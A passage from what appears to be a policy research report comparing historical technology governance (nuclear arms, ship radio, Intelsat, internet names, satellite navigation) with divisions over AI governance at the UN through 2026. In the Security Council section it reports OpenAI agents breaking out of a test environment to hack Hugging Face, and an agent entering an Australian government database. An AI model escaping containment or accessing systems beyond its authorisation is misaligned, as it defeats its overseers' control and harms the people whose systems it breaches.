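Only one of these cases had a single leader, so they cannot show that fragmentation rises steadily with concentration. The cases are also not independent, since states created both the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the nuclear ban treaty in response to problems with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American nuclear monopoly also coincided with the beginning of the Cold War, and there is no comparable monopoly from a calmer period to help separate their effects. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that a single large shock could have changed the outcome in the 1940s, so they look for lessons in how people made decisions as well as in how the talks ended. Their account of those decisions is stronger for Washington than for Moscow, because historians have written much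 less about the Soviet side.

Some of the differences they list between nuclear technology and AI suggest that common rules on AI will be harder to agree on. Private companies develop most AI, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology in its early decades. Bomb tests and missile deployments are also easier to observe from outside than AI development, and Hiroshima had shown everyone the danger before negotiations began. But they also think that today's great powers know more about each other than the superpowers of 1946 did, and that their interests are less directly opposed.

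For the outside-option model, the most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI may be how much a bigger lead is worth. Once a nuclear state can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little to its security. Its gain from going alone, *aL*, then stops growing, and it gives up less by joining an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which greater AI capability stops being useful. If no such point exists, the leading country may never reach the position the superpowers were in by 1968, when each could sign a treaty and keep nearly everything it wanted.

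## What do radio, satellites and the internet show?

Unlike nuclear weapons, most communications technologies become more useful as more people connect to them, so a leader that shuts others out also loses some of the benefit. One country or its leading company had a large early lead in ship radio, communications satellites, internet names and satellite navigation. Other governments objected to the leader's terms in all four cases, but the results ranged from a single rule for all ships to four separate navigation systems.

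### Marconi's closed radio network

Guglielmo Marconi founded his company in Britain in 1897, and by 1903 its system was the only one that could reach across the Atlantic. Its best customers were ships, which had no other way to send messages from the open sea. The company refused to exchange messages with anyone who used a competitor's equipment, a policy known as non-intercommunication. Balbi's *How Marconi Influenced Italian Telegraphic Policy* gives the example of the German emperor's brother, who sailed home from the United States on a ship with German apparatus and could not contact either coast because the Marconi stations would not answer.

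A made-up fleet shows why the company did this. Suppose 70 ships have Marconi sets, 30 have a rival's, and the two systems don't connect. A Marconi ship can call 69 others and a rival's ship only 29, so an owner buying a set will probably choose Marconi's. If the systems connect, every ship can call 99 others. Marconi's customers gain 30 contacts each, but the company loses the advantage that was bringing it new customers.

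The American, French and German governments suspected Britain of trying to extend its dominance in undersea cables to radio. In August 1903 Germany invited the United States, France, Austria, Hungary, Spain, Russia, Britain and Italy to a conference in Berlin. According to the minutes, *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903), the German chairman wanted to prevent any one system from gaining a monopoly, because radio was too new for anyone to know which system was best. The French delegate wanted to act early because rules would do more harm to private interests if they came later. Luigi Solari, an Italian naval officer, replied that competing systems would cause confusion and that governments should choose the best one for now, which by his criteria was Marconi's. Balbi reports that the Marconi Company was paying Solari from that year.

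Seven delegations signed a protocol that would oblige coast stations to serve every ship, whatever its equipment. The British and Italian delegations only promised to show it to their governments, and added reservations. Britain would have needed a new act of Parliament, because its law gave the government no control over radio traffic with ships outside British waters. Italy had a contract with Marconi that let the state use his patents free of charge if Italy's commercial stations communicated only with Marconi equipment for 14 years.

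At a second conference in Berlin in 1906, twenty-seven delegations made the duty to serve every ship Article 3 of a treaty. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) describes an all-out British effort to defeat the article, but Balbi writes that Britain accepted the principle at once and asked only to exempt some stations. Balbi's version is more convincing, because Marconi's managing director privately complained that Britain had reversed its position. The treaty let governments exempt particular coast stations if they opened others nearby that served everyone. About two-thirds of the delegations declared they would not use this exemption.

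Britain resisted much harder when the United States proposed the same duty between ships. Tower (1906), in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*, recalls the chief British delegate promising to fight the Americans "tooth and nail". Tower led the American delegation and had reason to make its victory sound impressive, but the outcome supports his account. The conference put the duty in a separate agreement so that Britain could sign the main treaty without it. Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal stayed out of this agreement, according to *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1906).

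The United States had pushed hardest for the rule, but it took more than five years to accept it. Marconi's American company sent its president, a former US attorney general, to tell the Senate that the treaty would take the company's property and give it to competitors. The Senate shelved the treaty in 1908 and approved it only in April 1912. By then, Marconi had conceded in Italy, changing the contract in 1911 so that the Italian government could ratify the treaty. In the summer of 1912, a few weeks after the *Titanic* sank, a conference in London moved the ship-to-ship duty into the main treaty (UK Treaty Series, 1913).

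Marconi's lead delayed a common rule by about nine years but did not prevent it. Several companies could already make radios, and the US Navy had used eight different systems at once, which showed that they worked together. The British government also had interests of its own, including the safety of its ships. AI resembles radio in that private companies own the technology and a government may not defend their position forever.

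### Intelsat and Intersputnik

In 1964 the United States was the only Western country that could launch a communications satellite, and Congress had already created a private company, Comsat, to run an international service. But a satellite call needs a ground station at both ends, so the United States needed partners. In August 1964 it founded Intelsat with other countries, most of them industrialised, to own a single worldwide system.

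Each member paid a share of the cost and had the same share of the votes. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. The voting rules are in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Most decisions needed a simple majority, which the United States had alone. The more important ones, such as the choice of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had, or 73.5 in all. American votes with those of Britain and France were enough:

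61 + 8.4 + 6.1 = 75.5

The European members had 30.5 votes and could block such a decision if they voted together, because the required margin was 12.5 and Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5. But for some decisions about the early satellites, the margin fell to 8.5 after sixty days, so the votes of those three countries were enough and the Europeans lost their veto.

New members reduced everyone's quota in proportion, but the agreement limited their combined share to 17%. Newcomers could therefore not push the American share below

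61% × (1 − 0.17) ≈ 50.6%

so the United States would keep its majority however many countries joined. Comsat also managed the whole system, besides casting the American votes.

The Soviet Union turned down an invitation to join. It would have received 0.5% of the votes, according to the CIA memorandum *Intersputnik* (1972). Soviet officials objected to the aim of a "single" global system, which they took as hostile to their own satellites. They also complained that only members of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which coordinates telephone and radio services, could join. This rule excluded China, East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam.

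In 1967 the Soviet Union proposed its own satellite organisation, Intersputnik, with one vote for each member. It presented the plan to the UN in August 1968, the month it invaded Czechoslovakia, one of the plan's co-sponsors. Nine communist countries had joined by 1972, when Intelsat had 83 members. The equal votes meant little, because only the Soviet Union could build and launch the satellites. The CIA expected Intersputnik to remain a regional service for television and military messages, since Soviet satellites of the time gave good coverage only of the northern hemisphere. This forecast was about right. Intelsat had grown to 108 members by the mid-1980s, according to *Cooperation and Competition*.

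The two organisations had different voting rules but otherwise conflicted little. In 1971 Washington and Moscow agreed to run their emergency hotline over both systems, and each built a ground station for the other's satellites. Both organisations also depended on the ITU to keep satellites from interfering with each other, and the Soviet Union did not create separate rules for the radio spectrum when it founded its rival institution.

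Intelsat's founders had agreed in 1964 to negotiate permanent terms later. The *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1981), which opened for signature in 1971 and took effect in 1973, gave each member one vote in an assembly of governments. In the more powerful Board of Governors, votes now depended on how much each member used the satellites, and no governor could cast more than 40% of them. Comsat also lost its guaranteed role as manager. As other countries made more calls, the American share fell to about a quarter in the 1980s without another negotiation. This automatic adjustment avoided the kind of dispute that China later had over its influence at the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank.

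China joined Intelsat in 1977, after the government in Taiwan left. Azerbaijan and Armenia joined in 1992 and 1993, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, soon after the Soviet Union broke up. The Soviet Union itself had not joined in the 1970s even though votes had become more equal, which suggests that the Cold War mattered at least as much as the voting formula.

American control of rockets had a longer-lasting effect than American votes. France and West Germany needed an American launcher for their Symphonie satellites, and the United States insisted that the satellites not compete commercially with Intelsat, so they were launched in 1974 and 1975 as experiments. The restriction strengthened the French case for a European rocket, and Ariane first flew in 1979. European governments built an alternative to American rockets while staying in Intelsat, which the United States had founded.

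### Internet names and the Dubai treaty

Computers find a website by looking up its name in a directory. The top level of this directory is a short file called the root, which lists the operators of endings such as .com and .fr. If two countries used different roots, the same address could lead to two different sites, so everyone benefits from sharing one root. The United States controlled the root because its government had paid for the early internet. In 1998 the Commerce Department gave the daily work of managing the root to the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a new non-profit in California, but kept the power to approve every change to the file.

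Other governments could only advise ICANN. The United States is not known to have deleted any country's domain ending, but many governments disliked depending on its goodwill. They raised the issue at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN meeting held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. China, Brazil and Iran wanted governments to take over, and shortly before the Tunis meeting the European Union also called for a new intergovernmental arrangement. The United States refused, and its oversight continued. In the final text, governments agreed that they should all have an equal role and set up an Internet Governance Forum, which could discuss the subject but not make decisions.

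The argument continued in Dubai in December 2012, when ITU members met to revise a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Russia, China and several Arab states wanted it to cover parts of the internet. The final treaty left out most of their proposals, including any role for the ITU in managing internet names. It kept an article on network security and another on spam, and a separate non-binding resolution dealt with the internet. American and European delegates feared that governments would use these provisions to justify censorship.

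Late in the conference, states voted 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions, to recognise every state's right of access to international telecommunications. Supporters included countries under American sanctions, which had practical reasons to want such a right. Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign the treaty, 89 (62%) did. Russia, China, Brazil and most African delegations signed, while the United States, Japan, India and nearly all European countries did not. The division did not simply follow alliances, since South Korea and Mexico signed.

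The practical effects were small. States that rejected the new treaty remained bound by the 1988 one, and calls and internet traffic continued to flow between the two groups. But the groups were still split over norms, because they disagreed about what governments may do to networks, and the new treaty did not resolve that disagreement.

The United States gave up its oversight of the root four years later, although its internet companies were far larger than they had been in 1998. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how extensively American agencies monitored internet traffic. ICANN and other technical organisations soon called for an end to the special American role. In March 2014 the Commerce Department agreed to hand over control, on condition that no government or group of governments replaced it. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, after a federal judge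 rejected a request by four American states to stop the transfer.

The United States gave up its special position without giving other governments a vote. ICANN's board now answers to a community of companies, technical experts and user groups, in which governments have a limited role. ICANN is still a Californian organisation, so it remains under American law. When Ukraine asked it to disconnect Russian domains in 2022, ICANN declined, saying it had to stay neutral.

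For more than twenty years, states have shared a single root, the internet's common address book, while disagreeing about what people may read online. China blocks many foreign websites, and a 2019 Russian law prepares the country to run its networks separately, with its own name system.

### GPS, Galileo and BeiDou

The American armed forces developed GPS for their own use and completed it in 1995. Anyone in the world can receive the signals free without joining anything, but only the American government decides how the system works. Until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, with errors of up to about 100 metres. President Clinton ended this practice, though the United States could still jam the civilian signal in a war zone.

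Russia had its own satellite navigation system, GLONASS, from the Soviet period. In 2002 the European Union approved Galileo, a civilian system, so that European airlines, banks and emergency services would not have to depend on a foreign military. The US government objected strongly. It had warned European defence ministers that Galileo's planned signals would overlap with a new American military signal, so American forces could not jam Galileo without damaging their own signal.

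The United States and Europe settled this dispute in June 2004. The Europeans moved their secure signal, both sides agreed on a common design for civilian signals, and the United States stopped opposing Galileo. Neither side received a vote over the other's system. Galileo began limited service in 2016, after long delays and at a cost of around €10 billion.

China invested in Galileo in 2003, but the Europeans kept it away from the most sensitive work. China had already launched experimental satellites of its own and concentrated on these, completing the worldwide BeiDou system in 2020. It planned a secure signal that overlapped with Galileo's, which gave the Europeans the same problem Galileo had given the Americans. In 2017, China and the United States jointly stated that the civilian signals of GPS and BeiDou were compatible. The operators also meet in a voluntary UN committee, founded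 in 2005, which works on technical questions by consensus.

Compatible satellite signals do not disrupt one another, and interoperable ones also let a receiver combine them. A receiver has to solve for four unknowns, its position in three dimensions and the error in its own clock, so it needs four satellites. Using a second system adds a fifth unknown, the difference between the two systems' clocks. In a narrow street with three GPS and three Galileo satellites in view, neither system can give a full position alone, but together they provide six measurements for five unknowns. Phones now routinely use all four global systems.

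### Which conditions led to shared rules?

| Case | Benefit of connecting | Cost of a substitute | Votes the leader shared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship radio | High, since any ship may need help from any other | Moderate, because several companies made radios | One for each country, and up to six with colonies | A common duty to connect, nine years after the first conference |
| Communications satellites | High, since calls need both countries | Very high, because it required rockets | A permanent American majority at first, later votes based on use | One nearly worldwide body and a small rival |
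| Internet root | Very high, since separate roots break addresses | Low for equipment | None to governments, but the United States gave up its own control | One root |
| Dubai treaty | Low, since traffic flowed without it | Low, because the 1988 treaty remained | One for each state, as in other ITU treaties | 89 signatories and 55 refusals |
| Satellite navigation | Moderate, since systems work alone but better together | High, around €10 billion for Galileo | None | Four global systems with compatible civilian signals |

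The internet root and the Dubai treaty are the most useful comparison because the United States led in both cases, during the same period. States kept one root but divided over the treaty, so the size of the American lead cannot explain the difference. Leaving the root would have cut a country's people off from part of the internet, while countries that refused the treaty lost almost nothing. The treaty also involved a deeper disagreement about state control, which would probably have divided governments even if several countries had shared the lead.

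The cost of building a substitute is a poor guide by itself. Anyone can copy the root file cheaply, yet no country has permanently replaced it, while Europe and China spent billions on navigation satellites. The cost of leaving has another part, the contacts that a country loses. If *V* is the value of independence, *B* the cost of building a substitute and *N* the loss of connection, a country leaves when

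V > B + N

For the root, *B* is small and *N* is very large. For satellite navigation, *B* is large but *N* is close to zero, because a country with its own satellites can keep using GPS. China valued independence highly because its armed forces could not rely on an American signal in a war with the United States.

Separate navigation systems did not produce a serious split over rules because each operator could harm the others by transmitting on the same frequencies, and its own users benefited from receivers that combined every system. Unlike the players in Krasner's coordination game, the operators could keep their own satellites and agree only on what had to be compatible.

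Sharing votes had less effect on whether states agreed than on how acceptable the agreement remained afterwards. Intelsat's new formula reduced American control as other countries used the system more, but it did not bring in the Soviet Union. The internet's root stayed united for 18 years under American oversight, and satellite navigation operators reached agreements without a shared voting system. Leading countries also shared power more readily when they needed something from others. Comsat needed foreign ground stations, whereas the American air force could broadcast from space without foreign permission.

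With radio, satellites and the internet, countries could interfere with one another or gain by connecting, so these cases give a favourable picture of the chances for common rules. The nuclear cases involved a much harder problem, because each side's security depended on the other having less.

### Does AI meet these conditions?

AI only partly meets the condition that connection brings a high benefit. A hospital in Brazil can use an American model whether or not that model works with a Chinese one, so the model loses little value if the United States and China have separate rules. Connection matters more for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, because they have to work with other companies' software. The Model Context Protocol, a common format for linking models to outside tools, is an early example. Anthropic released it in 2024, and its competitors OpenAI and Google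 adopted it the next year. They needed no treaty to do so, just as browser makers need none to display the same web page. Governments could also benefit from common formats for accident reports or for marking AI-generated images.

Limits on what developers may build are much more like the contested parts of the Dubai treaty. A government that rejects a limit can still trade, exchange accident reports and use foreign models. *N* in the formula is therefore low, and the history gives little reason to expect technical links to bring states to agree on such limits.

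The cost of a substitute depends on which part of AI a country wants to replace. Models are easy to replace because open-weight ones are free to download. Chips are costly to replace, as rockets and navigation satellites are. Depending on foreign chips is also worse than depending on GPS, because Europe could use GPS while it built Galileo, but a country under American export controls may lose access to the chips before its own are ready.

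No existing AI body gives other governments votes over American developers, and it is hard to find a formula that both leading powers would like. If votes followed computing power, using the shares of what companies have installed since 2022, the United States would have 72% and China 10%. A limit of 40% on any country, like Intelsat's, would help. Spreading the remaining 60% in proportion to computing power would give China about 21%:

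60% × 10 / 28 ≈ 21%

If each of the UN's 193 members had one vote, the United States would hold 0.5% of the votes, the same share that the Soviet Union refused at Intelsat. The United States has much less reason to accept such a vote than it had to share Intelsat, because its AI companies can serve foreign customers from data centres at home, without needing a partner at the other end of every connection. They do need access to foreign markets, which gives a large buyer such as the European Union some bargaining power.

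Satellite navigation is therefore the closest precedent for AI. If AI followed it, the United States and China would have separate systems, with narrow agreements where one country's technology could disrupt the other's, for instance when AI agents cross into foreign networks. Compliance would be harder to check than it is for satellites. A receiver on the ground can measure whether a satellite is transmitting on the wrong frequency, but a government that finds an unknown agent in its networks may not be able to tell whose it is.

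## How have states divided over civilian AI governance since 2024?

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, its first resolution on AI. In November 2026 one of its committees approved another by 79 votes to 57. The United States led in AI on both dates, so its lead alone cannot explain the change. The sides also shifted during 2026. In February the United States was almost alone in a UN vote, and its allies voted with China. In November those allies voted with the United States, against China, Russia and much of the developing world.

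| Date | Text or body | Outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American resolution on safe AI | Consensus | Led it | Co-sponsored it |
| July 2024 | Chinese resolution on access to AI | Consensus | Supported it | Led it |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | About 60 signatories | Refused | Signed |
| August 2025 | UN panel and dialogue | Consensus | Let it pass | Supported it |
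| February 2026 | Members of the UN panel | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions | Against | In favour |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | More than 80 signatories | Signed | Signed |
| September 2026 | Channel for AI incidents | Bilateral agreement | Agreed | Agreed |
| November 2026 | Russian draft on the panel and dialogue | 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions | Against | In favour |

### Two resolutions without a vote

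The Biden administration led the negotiations on the UN General Assembly's March 2024 resolution, which promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and respect for human rights in its design and use. More than 120 other states backed it, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). China was among them, and in July the Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution urging rich countries to narrow the gap with poorer ones so that all could use AI on equal terms. The United States supported that resolution, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reports.

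The United States and China each sponsored a resolution that reflected its own interests. The United States, which had the leading developers, wanted to discuss how to build AI safely, while China, which was under American chip controls, wanted to discuss who could get the technology. China's resolution called for an open and non-discriminatory business environment. The United States could accept this without changing its export controls because neither resolution was binding.

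Adoption without a vote is also weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because it means only that no delegation asked for one. A government may stay silent about a text it dislikes but expects to ignore. States did agree on general aims in 2024, but nobody had tested that consensus on anything that would require a government to spend money or give up freedom of action.

### Paris and New Delhi

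The United States and China both signed the statement at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 signatories, including China, India and the European Union, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, while the British government complained that the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal seriously enough with national security. The two refusals therefore don't amount to a bloc with norms of its own.

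A year later, at the summit in New Delhi, more than 80 countries signed a declaration, this time including the United States and Britain as well as China. Judging by signatures, the division had narrowed, but the declaration relied on voluntary initiatives and set no firm obligations. It resembles Drezner's sham standards, because *K* in the outside-option model, which is what the leader gives up by obeying the rules, was close to zero. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

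### The UN panel, from consensus to a vote

On 26 August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the two bodies it had promised in the Global Digital Compact. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who review existing research on AI and report every year, and a dialogue in which governments discuss AI governance with companies, researchers and civil society. The Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

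The United States let the AI panel through, though it could easily have objected. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on a routine technical update about cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. It cast the only vote against that text, with 114 countries in favour and 19 abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

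A late compromise may have helped. An earlier draft would have had governments negotiate a declaration on priorities for AI governance. Under the final version, the co-chairs of the second dialogue, due in New York in 2027, would instead consult governments on "common understandings", which would feed into a later review of the Global Digital Compact. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* describes this as the most significant change in the final text. Consultations commit states to less than a negotiated declaration would. The compromise became important again in November 2026.

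American policy hardened within weeks. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. When the Secretary-General proposed the panel's 40 members, the United States asked for a recorded vote, which is unusual for an appointment of this kind. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the margin as overwhelming. That is true of the votes cast, but 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so the 117 were 61% of the membership.

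The American delegation argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The panel can only publish reports, so this is hard to defend as a description of its powers. It makes more sense as a worry about what might come later. Climate negotiators have relied for decades on the reports of a UN scientific panel, and an authoritative account of AI's risks could likewise become the basis for rules. A country that expects to oppose those rules has some reason to resist the panel at the start, when doing so is easy.

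The vote is mixed evidence for the claim that concentrated AI capability fragments governance norms. The United States rejected the panel, but it had accepted it six months earlier, under the same president and with much the same lead in chips. Its refusal did not split the other states, since its allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel along with Russia and China. No rival panel followed. The panel's experts, including two Americans, started work and had published a brief on the risks of AI agents by September.

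### The Security Council debate

That brief concerned a July 2026 attack in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By then AI had become a general concern at the UN. Speakers raised it in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's yearly debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

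France held the presidency of the Security Council in September and used it to call a ministerial meeting on the 23rd. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from advanced AI, including the loss of human control. France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it gives more people access to expertise that can be used for cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

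Kratsios answered for the United States that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for restrictions and close cooperation. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that Fu accused major powers, without naming them, of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony. In his speech to the Assembly, President Trump had said that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay ahead.

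Fu and Trump agreed on almost nothing except that the American lead mattered. This is some of the most direct evidence that concentrated capability fragments governance norms, since both governments connected the lead to their positions on common rules. The evidence is weaker because China's position is not new. At the UN internet summit twenty years earlier, China already wanted governments to take over the management of internet names, and it would probably favour a large role for the UN in AI even without the American lead.

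Agreement was also hard to reach in the Security Council because the United States, China and Russia can each veto a binding resolution. Any binding rule on frontier AI would therefore need the consent of both leading AI powers, the United States and China. Bernard Baruch could not solve the veto problem in 1946, when he sought international control of atomic energy, and it is no easier to solve now.

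### A narrow deal with China

The United States and China made a small agreement on AI while their diplomats disagreed in New York. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The United States called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as the Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026).

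Trump explained why he would go no further: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

This is very nearly the outside-option model in a leader's own words. But politicians do not always give their real reasons in public, and "we are winning" is an attractive reason to give. Trump has also withdrawn the United States from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, where no American technological lead was at stake. His general dislike of multilateral commitments might have led to the same AI policy even if the two countries had been level in AI.

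The incident channel is what one would expect if the leader fears accidents in its rival's laboratories, because China could use it to warn of an agent that has escaped into foreign networks. The channel also doesn't require either side to slow down, admit inspectors or reveal how a model works. The two countries therefore agreed where *K* was low and both would benefit, and stopped where, by Trump's account, the leader would have had to share something.

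Other governments have meanwhile formed their own coalitions. The Center on International Cooperation describes AI diplomacy in September as moving on three scales at once: the Chinese-American deal, coalitions of like-minded states, and the UN's universal bodies. Finland and Norway led one coalition effort, a joint declaration that not all the main AI powers joined. Such coalitions can make a wider agreement easier to reach, but they have no power over a developer whose government stays outside.

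### Russia's draft in the Second Committee

The sharpest division so far came on 24 November 2026 in the Second Committee, where all UN members deal with economic questions. Russia had proposed a resolution with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. Its title referred to support for the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026).

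Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* reports, based on the Russian delegation's account, that the sponsors stressed the importance of preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI and called for developing countries to have wider access to it. They also affirmed the UN's role in discussing AI and the protection of human rights throughout the life of AI systems. They left out military uses.

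Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) reports that Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran, Mexico and Qatar voted for a Russian resolution on regulating AI in a UN committee. The United States, Britain, the European Union's members, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Switzerland, Norway and Paraguay opposed it.

Few of the opponents attacked the aims of the draft. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives their reasons from the UN's press release:

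- The United States said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others.
- Britain said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus.
- Ireland, for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

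The history of the panel helps explain the European objection. In August 2025 governments had agreed, with some difficulty, to use consultations and a later review to reach common understandings. A resolution on AI governance before that review could prejudge the result. Even Mexico, which voted for the text, asked the others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Russia replied that it was not creating any duplicate process.

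Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, gave a less charitable explanation. In Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), he said that Western countries were using pretexts to delay decisions, especially on technology sharing and development assistance. Sputnik belongs to the Russian state, and Chumakov was defending his own draft. But if he is right about what Western countries were resisting, it fits the expectation that concentration should divide states most over access to the technology, where the American advantage is greatest. A text about testing methods might have passed without trouble. The Western statements do not show whether he is right, because a government that objected to sharing technology would have good reason to talk about procedure instead.

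The number of abstentions is uncertain. Russian outlets, citing Russian diplomats, report 42, while EconoTimes reports 47. The higher figure may be a mistake, because the same article also reports 47 abstentions for a text on international trade, and that yearly text drew 47 abstentions in 2024 too, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*. But 47 abstentions would bring the total number of delegations to 183, which is closer to the turnout in other votes on the same occasion. Abstentions do not count towards the result, and 58% of the delegations that voted yes or no supported the draft.

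### An AI split or an old UN split?

The 79 to 57 vote on the Russian draft looks less like a division over AI when compared with votes on unrelated subjects. On 18 December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly voted 119 to 55 for a text on a "democratic and equitable international order" and 122 to 56 for one on unilateral coercive measures, the UN's usual term for sanctions that a state imposes on its own (*General Assembly*, 2025). Almost the same number of states opposed the Russian draft, and they were probably largely the same governments. If all 27 EU members voted against it, they made up nearly half of the opposition.

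Surprisingly, Russia's initiative got about 40 fewer votes than those other texts, and about 40 states abstained. The usual opponents seem to have opposed it again, while a third of the usual majority withheld support. Some governments may not have wanted to be seen backing a Russian initiative during the war in Ukraine. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing countries to take part properly in the second global dialogue.

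The Assembly does not always split this way on digital subjects. At the same meeting in December 2025, states approved a resolution on human rights and digital technologies by 174 votes to 3, with 4 abstentions. In the Second Committee that autumn, only Argentina and the United States opposed the yearly text on information technology for development, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. European governments were on the majority side then, a year before they voted against Russia's draft, so they cannot have been objecting to UN resolutions on technology as such.

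The United States, by contrast, has been voting against many UN texts. In November 2026 it opposed the trade text, along with Argentina and Israel. It also opposed a text on sand and dust storms because that text referred to meetings in Tehran. The committee decided twelve of its thirteen resolutions by recorded vote. American opposition to a UN text on AI is therefore weak evidence of a policy specific to AI, and much weaker evidence of a policy that comes from the American lead in AI.

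The committee's vote is only a recommendation to the full Assembly, which is due to consider the non-binding draft in December 2026. The same governments sit in both, so the draft will probably pass unless the sponsors change it or some of the 79 change their minds.

### What each side is defending

American officials can make a better case against UN rules on AI than their votes suggest. Most UN members have no company that trains frontier models, so a worldwide rule would mostly come from governments that bear none of its direct costs. Many of those governments also censor their own citizens and might use safety as an excuse to control what models may output. AI changes quickly and UN texts are slow to revise, so a rule that favours one technique could still be in force after developers have found a safer one. Voters can remove a national government that regulates badly, but they cannot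 remove a UN body.

The argument from accountability also works against the United States, because domestic control is sufficient only when the harm stays within the country. An OpenAI agent got into the Australian government's database, and Australians could not vote for or against the officials who oversee OpenAI.

China argues that harms of this kind expose every country to risk, so every country should help write the rules, and that the UN is the only organisation to which nearly all of them belong. The argument is serious, and it also suits China, which can count on many friendly votes in the General Assembly. It would be more persuasive if China applied it consistently. China denounces technological monopoly while restricting exports from its own near-monopoly on gallium, and it promotes its own AI organisation, WAICO, outside the UN.

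European governments want an international process that the largest powers do not control. When the Assembly created the panel, Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence and the role of companies, researchers and civil society in the dialogue. Reports from independent experts are harder to dismiss as American or Chinese propaganda. The European preference for consensus is also practical, because a rule that passes with 58% of the vote will not restrain the country with most of the computing power if that country objects. But consensus gives every opponent a veto, and poorer states may wait a long time for the right procedure. Europe has also lost credibility as a regulator by postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems.

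Russia's conduct differs most from its stated positions. It presented a text on human rights co-sponsored by North Korea. It also kept military AI out of a resolution against concentrated technological power, and its ambassador sees no reason for further limits on military AI, according to 72news.ru.

The Group of 77, a coalition of 134 developing countries that usually negotiates with China, complains that its members will have to live with AI systems that others design, and that few of them have the chips, engineers or diplomats to influence the design. Governments that cannot afford to send an expert to a meeting gain little from being invited. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the group in August 2025, asked for the "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance". He added that the group had been flexible in the negotiations but had not given up its core demands,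 especially for help in building skills and technology.

The group's members do not all vote the same way on this. Russia, Belarus and Mexico voted for the Russian draft but do not belong to the group, so at most 76 of the 79 votes in favour came from members. At least 58 members therefore abstained, stayed away or voted no. Paraguay, a member, has twice sided with the United States. Votes in New York for wider access to AI are also weak evidence of what governments will pay for, because voting costs nothing. Zambia said the money for poorer countries to attend the next dialogue was still missing.

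## How have states divided over military AI?

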